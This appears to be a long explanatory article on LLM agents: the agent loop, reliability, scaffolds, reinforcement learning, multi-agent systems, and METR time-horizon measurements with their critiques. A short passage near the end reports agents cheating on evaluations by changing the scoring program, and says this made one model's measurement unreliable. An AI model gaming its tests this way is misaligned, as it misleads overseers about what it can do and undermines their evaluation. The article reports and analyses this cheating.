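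Nvidia's DreamGen, from 2025, taught a physical robot new skills through generated demonstrations instead of having it practise in a world that responded to it. The researchers used a video model to generate clips of a humanoid robot doing new tasks, estimated the movements in each clip, and trained the robot's control software on them. The robot learned 22 new behaviours, although people had demonstrated only one task by remote control, picking up objects and putting them down.

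Physical errors in generated video matter much more for training robots than for entertainment. If a video shows badly aimed shots going in, a viewer may not notice, but a robot that practises in that simulated world could learn to aim badly. Li and colleagues made a video model follow physical conditions more closely, but have not yet tested whether this helps a robot.

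## How do LLM agents work, and what made them more reliable?

An LLM agent works in a loop in which the LLM writes commands and the scaffold returns the results. Agents have become more reliable because developers started from stronger LLMs, gave them better tools, trained them on tasks that a program can check, and let them use more computation on each task.

### The agent loop

In outline, a scaffold runs a program like this:

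```
context = instructions + descriptions of the tools + the user's goal
repeat until the step limit:
    reply = LLM(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply is a final answer: return it and stop
    result = run the tool call in reply
    add result to context
stop and report that the task is unfinished
```

The context is everything the LLM receives as input. The LLM itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever an agent needs to know about its earlier steps has to be in the context. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the context at step $t$ as:

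$$c_t=(o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$$

Here each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation, such as the output of a command. The LLM assigns a probability $\pi(a_t\mid c_t)$ to each possible next action, and the system picks one.

To repair the program that crashes on empty files, for example, an agent may first write a short script that causes the crash. The error message and the result of each attempted fix go into the context. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in its coding agent's successful runs. From the fifth step onwards, the agent's most common actions in those runs were editing a file and running code.

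### Thinking between actions

ReAct added one kind of action to the loop, which Yao and colleagues call a thought. A thought is a piece of text that has no effect outside the context. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of commands and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of possible texts, the agent now chooses from both:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L}$$

An agent can use thoughts to split a goal into parts, keep track of what it has done, or change its plan when something unexpected happens.

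Yao and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving objects in a simulated house. They gave Google's PaLM model a few examples of people solving similar tasks, with or without the people's thoughts written out. Using the best of six sets of examples, the agent completed 71% of the games with thoughts and 45% without. Agents without thoughts lost track of where objects were, and one kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

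Thoughts helped less with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% when PaLM reasoned without looking anything up. In a sample of wrong answers, made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without lookups and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

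*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts caused the improvement. In its experiments, success depended mostly on how closely the examples resembled the new task, and even replacing words with synonyms could worsen the agent's performance. This is a serious objection to the ALFWorld result, but it applies less to newer LLMs, which learn to reason during training and don't need to copy the method from a few examples.

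### Tools, memory and screens

In a structured tool call, the LLM writes the tool's name and a value for each of its inputs in a fixed format, so that the scaffold can identify exactly which command to run. SWE-agent's editing command, for example, takes the first and last lines to replace, and the new text. If the format is wrong, the scaffold returns an error message and the LLM tries again.

LLMs choose tools by reading their descriptions, so an unclear description can lead to the wrong choice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that tried a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

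The context grows with every step, and LLMs can only take in a limited number of tokens (128,000 for the version of GPT-4 that Yang and colleagues used). Even below the limit, old results take computation to process and can distract the model. SWE-agent keeps the last five results in full and shortens each earlier one to a single line. When Yang and colleagues kept the whole history instead, SWE-agent solved 15% of the problems, down from 18%.

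Agents can also store notes outside the context. Anthropic's research agent saves its plan before it starts searching, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise disappear. The system also saves its progress regularly so it can resume after an error.

Many programs work only through windows and buttons. To control them, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a mouse click or text to type, and the scaffold carries out that action and takes another screenshot. In 2024, Yang and colleagues still thought LLMs lacked the visual understanding for this. Developers have since trained models specifically for it. *CUA-SWE* (2026) names UI-TARS, which learned to act from screenshots, and OpenCUA, which provides both recorded demonstrations and trained models.

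### Why early agents failed

The agents of 2023 often got stuck repeating a failing command. Yang and colleagues measured a similar problem in SWE-agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of its runs. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

Repeated failed edits explained only 23.4% of SWE-agent's failures. In about half of the failures, the agent wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow. So these agents often didn't understand the problem well enough, and they recovered badly from mistakes.

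In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the second weakness with a task that requires almost no understanding. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake.

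To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the context contained, the more new errors the models made. LLMs learn to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a series of mistakes may be another mistake. Larger models handled long contexts better, but still made more errors when the context included their own earlier ones. Errors build up in a similar way when a video model continues from its own frames.

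### How errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any error ruins the task, the probability of completing $n$ steps is:

$$P=p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to give the longest task an agent can complete with probability $s$:

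$$H_s\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement that looks small on a test of single steps can therefore make an agent useful for tasks ten times as long.

The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of these errors, 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%. A coding agent can often do this because a failed test shows that something is wrong. Some errors can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

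The formula can also be too optimistic, because errors aren't independent. In the adding task, a constant accuracy of 99% would have given even odds of reaching turn 69 without an error. But the models started close to perfect and became less accurate as the task went on.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to results from METR. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time. The probability of success on a task of length $t$ is then:

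$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

The half-life $h$ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 25% of two-hour tasks. For an 80% chance of success, tasks have to be about a third as long as the half-life, and for 99%, about one seventieth as long.

METR had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks 50% of the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Ord's half-life formula gives 19 minutes at 80%, which is fairly close. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that task lengths at 80% success were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50%, while the formula implies about 3 times.

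In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the claim of a constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets how long a task the agent can manage, and $k$ describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if $k=1$ and falls if $k<1$. The estimates of $k$ for AI agents were around 0.6, so Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

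This conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 100 minutes. The agent then fails 28% of 10-minute tasks. Lengthening tasks from 100 to 110 minutes reduces its successes by only about 7%, because it was already failing nearly all the hard ones. The risk of failure per minute therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

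Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can't show whether the risk falls within a task, and uses repeated attempts at the same task to learn more. If the risk is constant, four attempts should all succeed half the time on tasks a quarter as long as those where a single attempt succeeds half the time. In an analysis that Zhao cites, the tasks only had to be about 2.3 times shorter. An agent's attempts at the same task therefore succeed or fail together more often than a constant risk predicts.

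Zhao's estimates suggest that the risk of failure rises during a task for each of the five most capable models in METR's older data. In the newer data, nine of the ten leading models show the same pattern in the main analysis, but none clearly does when Zhao includes only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The pattern could also have another cause. For example, longer tasks may be harder for agents than the extra time people need would suggest. To settle this, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

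The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb for tasks that an agent completes about 50% of the time, but it is a poor guide to very reliable work. According to Ord, the more flexible curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

### What made agents more reliable?

The table gives one before-and-after comparison for each of the main explanations.

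| Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger base model: Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | SWE-bench problems solved in a single attempt | 1.96% | 3.79% |
| Better scaffold: plain command line to SWE-agent, both with GPT-4 Turbo | 300 SWE-bench problems | 11.0% | 18.0% |
| Reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | Additions completed in one reply | Fewer than 4 | More than 100 |
| More computation: one PaLM answer to the most common of 21 | Questions about several Wikipedia passages | 29.4% | 33.4% |
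| Practice: an older shopping agent before and after training in a simulated shop | Purchases that met every requirement | 29.1% | 28.7% |

**Stronger base models** made agents more reliable because they make fewer mistakes at each step and understand more of the problem. METR read transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one used tools much better and was more likely to change its approach after a mistake. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved its agents more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

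The model that does better in a single attempt doesn't always make the better agent. Claude 3 Opus solved almost three times as many SWE-bench problems as GPT-4 Turbo in one attempt, but inside the SWE-agent scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus solved 10.5%. Yang and colleagues had designed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain part of the reversal.

**Better scaffolds.** On the same 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% in a single attempt and 11% once it could run commands and see the results. The loop alone therefore roughly quadrupled its score, though the average cost of a solved problem rose from $0.13 to $1.46. SWE-agent then added commands designed for an LLM. Yang and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

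| Version of SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No check for syntax errors after an edit | 15.0% |
| Whole files on display instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results one at a time instead of in a list | 12.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |

Showing the agent search results one at a time, as many editors designed for people do, was worse than giving it no search commands, because the agent looked through every result and used up its budget. The syntax check rejected faulty edits before they could cause further errors. With only 300 problems, chance could explain the smallest differences in the table, but probably not the largest.

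Scaffolds can be simple. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with three fixed stages: find the fault, repair it and test the repair. Agentless was competitive with more complicated agents. Models that make fewer basic mistakes probably need less of the help that SWE-agent gave GPT-4 Turbo.

**Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, made this method the centre of attention. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each result, for example by comparing a number with the correct answer or running a set of tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek scored each attempt relative to the others at the same problem:

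$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success gets a score of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs a model that can already solve the problem occasionally.

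This training doesn't require anyone to write example solutions, and the LLM learns from situations created by its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained this way to think before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. The training may not be the only reason, because the models' earlier thoughts were no longer in the context, and ordinary models also improved when the researchers removed their earlier answers.

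Long tasks make reinforcement learning harder. If an agent takes a hundred steps and the final test fails, a single reward doesn't show which step caused the failure. *SWE-MILE*, from September 2026, addresses this in software engineering by giving credit for milestones along the way.

Models such as o1 use more computation per answer by writing a long chain of reasoning before they reply. In *State of AI Report 2024*, Benaich (2024) called this a new way to scale AI that gives better results on some hard problems but makes answers slower and more expensive.

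The jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 reflects both reinforcement learning and the chance to reason first, since V3 had to answer immediately. When Sinha and colleagues let ordinary models write out their steps, those models also completed many more additions, though models trained with reinforcement learning did best. Voting among many separate answers helped only slightly. If a task needs a hundred steps in the right order, most short attempts fail, and a vote among them does no better.

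**Practice environments.** An agent can learn by trial and error in a copy of a website or software project, where mistakes do no harm and a program scores the result. *CUA-SWE* describes a recent example in which an agent writes software, operates it through the screen and receives automatic test results.

Practice alone isn't enough. The shopping agent in the table learned from about 1,000 human demonstrations and then practised on more than 10,000 shopping instructions, but the practice didn't make it buy the right product more often. A stronger LLM can gain a lot from a little practice. Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer. Before this training, ReAct was the worst of four methods for these models, and afterwards it was the best. A trained model with 8 billion parameters then beat one with 62 billion that had only seen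 examples in its prompt.

Companies made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Since 2024, the length of task that agents can complete has grown about twice as fast as before. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning, but also mentions Ord's view that more computation per answer was the main cause. Public comparisons can't separate the two, since reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. The other changes seem to explain less of the acceleration, because base models were already improving before 2024 and the clearest gains from scaffolds came with GPT-4 Turbo.

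### Why is progress faster where a program can check the result?

Software tests can score millions of attempts cheaply, which makes reinforcement learning practical on a large scale. After training, an agent can also run the tests, see that its work is wrong and try again. A company can even use an unreliable model by discarding the bad results. Benaich gives the example of TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests and recommends only those that build, run reliably and cover code that the existing tests missed.

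Most work has no such check, because a program can't easily test whether a market report is insightful or a holiday plan suits a family. Anthropic has another LLM grade its research agent's reports for accuracy, completeness and the quality of their sources. Human testers still found a fault that this grading had missed. Early versions of the agent tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers.

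METR likewise found that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been pointed to. All the tasks behind Ord's half-life could be scored automatically, so agents are probably less reliable at ordinary office work than those results suggest. Training with automatic checks also rewards anything that passes them, including cheating.

### Are several agents better than one?

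In a multi-agent system, several LLM agents share a task. Usually a lead agent divides the work, sends instructions to subagents and combines their results. Each subagent has its own context, so together they can read far more than one agent could.

Anthropic's system did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own research test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, it split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question, and others gave such vague instructions that several subagents did the same search.

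The system also used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with 4 times for a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in results. Much of the system's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent could perhaps also do with a higher token limit.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a team of agents the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent did as well as the team or better on questions that require linking several facts. One reason is that agents in a team have to pass each other summaries of their findings, which can lose information but can't add any. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context.

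Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with the same tools and computing budget. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70% worse on a planning task. Every team design they tried did worse than a single agent on planning. Financial analysis splits easily into separate parts, but in planning each step depends on the one before.

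Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with 4.4 when a lead agent checked the work. Kim and colleagues' formula explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it can't predict exactly how well a team will do, but it correctly predicted the best design in 87% of the cases they had held back to test it.

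Adding agents doesn't make up for a weak model. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got worse as the team of agents grew. Models about ten times larger improved at first, but their accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once the team passed its best size.

A single agent can also take over the specialists' roles by loading a set of instructions, called a skill, for each part of a job. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this comes close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. It works less well when the agent has many skills that are easy to confuse. Grouping them helps because the agent can choose a group first and then a skill within it.

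## How much can agents do on their own?

In tests by METR, the best agents of late 2026 succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. They are less reliable on the work that researchers at AI companies give them, and even less reliable on tasks that require judgment.

### From Devin to today's coding agents

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, a coding agent that it called the first AI software engineer. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, about seven times the share that Claude 2 had solved in single attempts five months earlier.

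That October, Anthropic released a trial version of "computer use", which let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate ordinary programs through the screen. The usual test is OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a working computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72% of the tasks, while Claude completed 14.9%, or 22% when allowed more steps. The same model solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

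Agents soon scored much higher on both benchmarks. A comment in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts the best SWE-bench result at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of OSWorld in March 2026, slightly above the human score.

A fix can pass the tests and still not be good enough to use. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the software's maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. Once agents solve most of a benchmark, it can no longer measure how much better the next agent is.

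### How METR measures a time horizon

METR instead expresses an agent's ability in human working time. The 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task that an agent should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.
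2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the equation:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ is the agent's ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $p(t)$ is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon $h$ is:

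$$h=2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 4.2 and $\beta$ is 0.6, the time horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. On tasks twice as long, the agent succeeds about 35% of the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 26 minutes. These values are close to METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

An agent's time horizon is different from the time it spends working. METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running for many hours doesn't prove that an agent has a long time horizon, either. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic saying in late 2025 that Claude could work for more than 30 hours and build a whole Slack-style chat app without human help. METR estimated that Anthropic's new models that autumn had time horizons of between two and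 about five hours.

An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks at its time horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again therefore doesn't help with many of the tasks it fails.

### From a few minutes to a work week

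| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
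| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – |

The first five rows come from METR's revised estimates of early 2026, which used 228 tasks instead of the original 170. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. By then METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because too few of its tasks were that long.

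METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. He credits The Information for both figures.

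If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows each year by a factor of:

$$G=2^{12/d}$$

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that agents' horizon had doubled every seven months over the previous six years. At that rate, a one-week horizon would grow to about 3.3 weeks in a year. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow to about ten weeks.

As a rough check, the table's growth from 3.5 minutes to 40 hours takes about 9.4 doublings over the 42 months between the two releases, or one doubling about every 4.5 months on average. That is plausible if growth was slower at first and then sped up. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

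### Objections to the chart

The time-horizon chart became famous well beyond AI research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying it for signs that the boom was speeding up or ending. The chart's critics dispute its measurements and the conclusions people draw from them.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers, because its tasks are unrealistic. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for matters of judgment. None of the tasks involves working with other agents, and few involve limited resources or penalties for mistakes.

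METR largely accepts this description, and Witkin's list comes from METR's own paper. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. But METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points, so the chart is better evidence of how quickly agents are improving than of which jobs they can do.

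Witkin also criticises METR for basing its human completion times on a small, biased sample of its own peers. People typically made about four attempts per task. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours.

If all the human times were double their true values, correcting them would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that depend on task length are more serious. If experts overestimate long tasks more than short ones, progress looks faster than it was. This matters especially for the work-week figure, because it depends on the longest tasks, which are the hardest to time.

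**Time and difficulty.** METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the equation with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

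The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for an agent than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted the results on tasks they had held back better than METR's method did, on all 12 of their measures.

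This mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's rescaled ability $\alpha$ directly, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. But the relationship may not stay straight for tasks that take several weeks, and another flat stretch there could make the horizon rise sharply with little real improvement.

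Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. We therefore can't conclude from the time horizon's exponential growth that capability itself grows exponentially.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, running from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as ones it usually solves, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

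The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in early 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the newer set is better, but a change like this could by itself make progress look a fifth faster.

An agent may pass a test by cheating, for example by changing the program that scores it. METR searches the runs for signs of cheating with LLMs and keywords, and several people then check the suspicious runs and correct the scores. This works if cheating is rare, but cheating made the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable in 2026. Counting such runs as successes makes the measured horizon too long, while counting them as failures may make it too short, because the agent might have solved some of the tasks honestly.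 Leaving the runs out changes the mix of tasks, and the tasks where cheating is easy may be harder or easier than the rest.

### How often do agents succeed at real work?

OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. They avoid one problem with benchmarks, because people needed the work done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, groups the tasks by how long they would take a person:

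| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work made a large difference. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives four of the rates in this table, and OpenAI gives the one for launching a training run:

| Type of task | Success without human help |
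|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

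These figures are estimates. For its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures exaggerate the progress if researchers learned to avoid the jobs that agents fail at, and understate it if researchers started handing over harder work of the same length.

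OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew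 much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Part of this gap comes from different ways of counting time. METR's testers don't know the project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI's estimates are based on such an expert's time, a tenfold correction would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The remaining gap fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messy work.

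The choice of 80% also matters a great deal. As a rough exercise, we can draw METR's logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the groups as 3-hour and 6-hour tasks:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% values are very uncertain because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups, but the October value is close to Naam's 16 minutes. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing at some short ones. If so, Naam is right that people still can't leave most work to agents without checking it, but his figures are compatible with fast progress.

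A similar pattern had appeared in METR's tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in METR's first estimate, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon later caught up in METR's tests, reaching 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in Naam's version of the chart.

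OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these failures. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. Some researchers complained, though, of "AI slop" that they had to check closely before using it in larger experiments.

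### Judgment and new ideas

METR's November update also included tasks with no automatic test of success. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

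METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because people have to judge every result. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures. These mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

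A test from July shows how agents do on research where success is easy to measure but good ideas are hard to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Their 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500 and mostly spent on ideas that failed.

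METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the volunteers' work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

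METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than people only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, but they are rough, and the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

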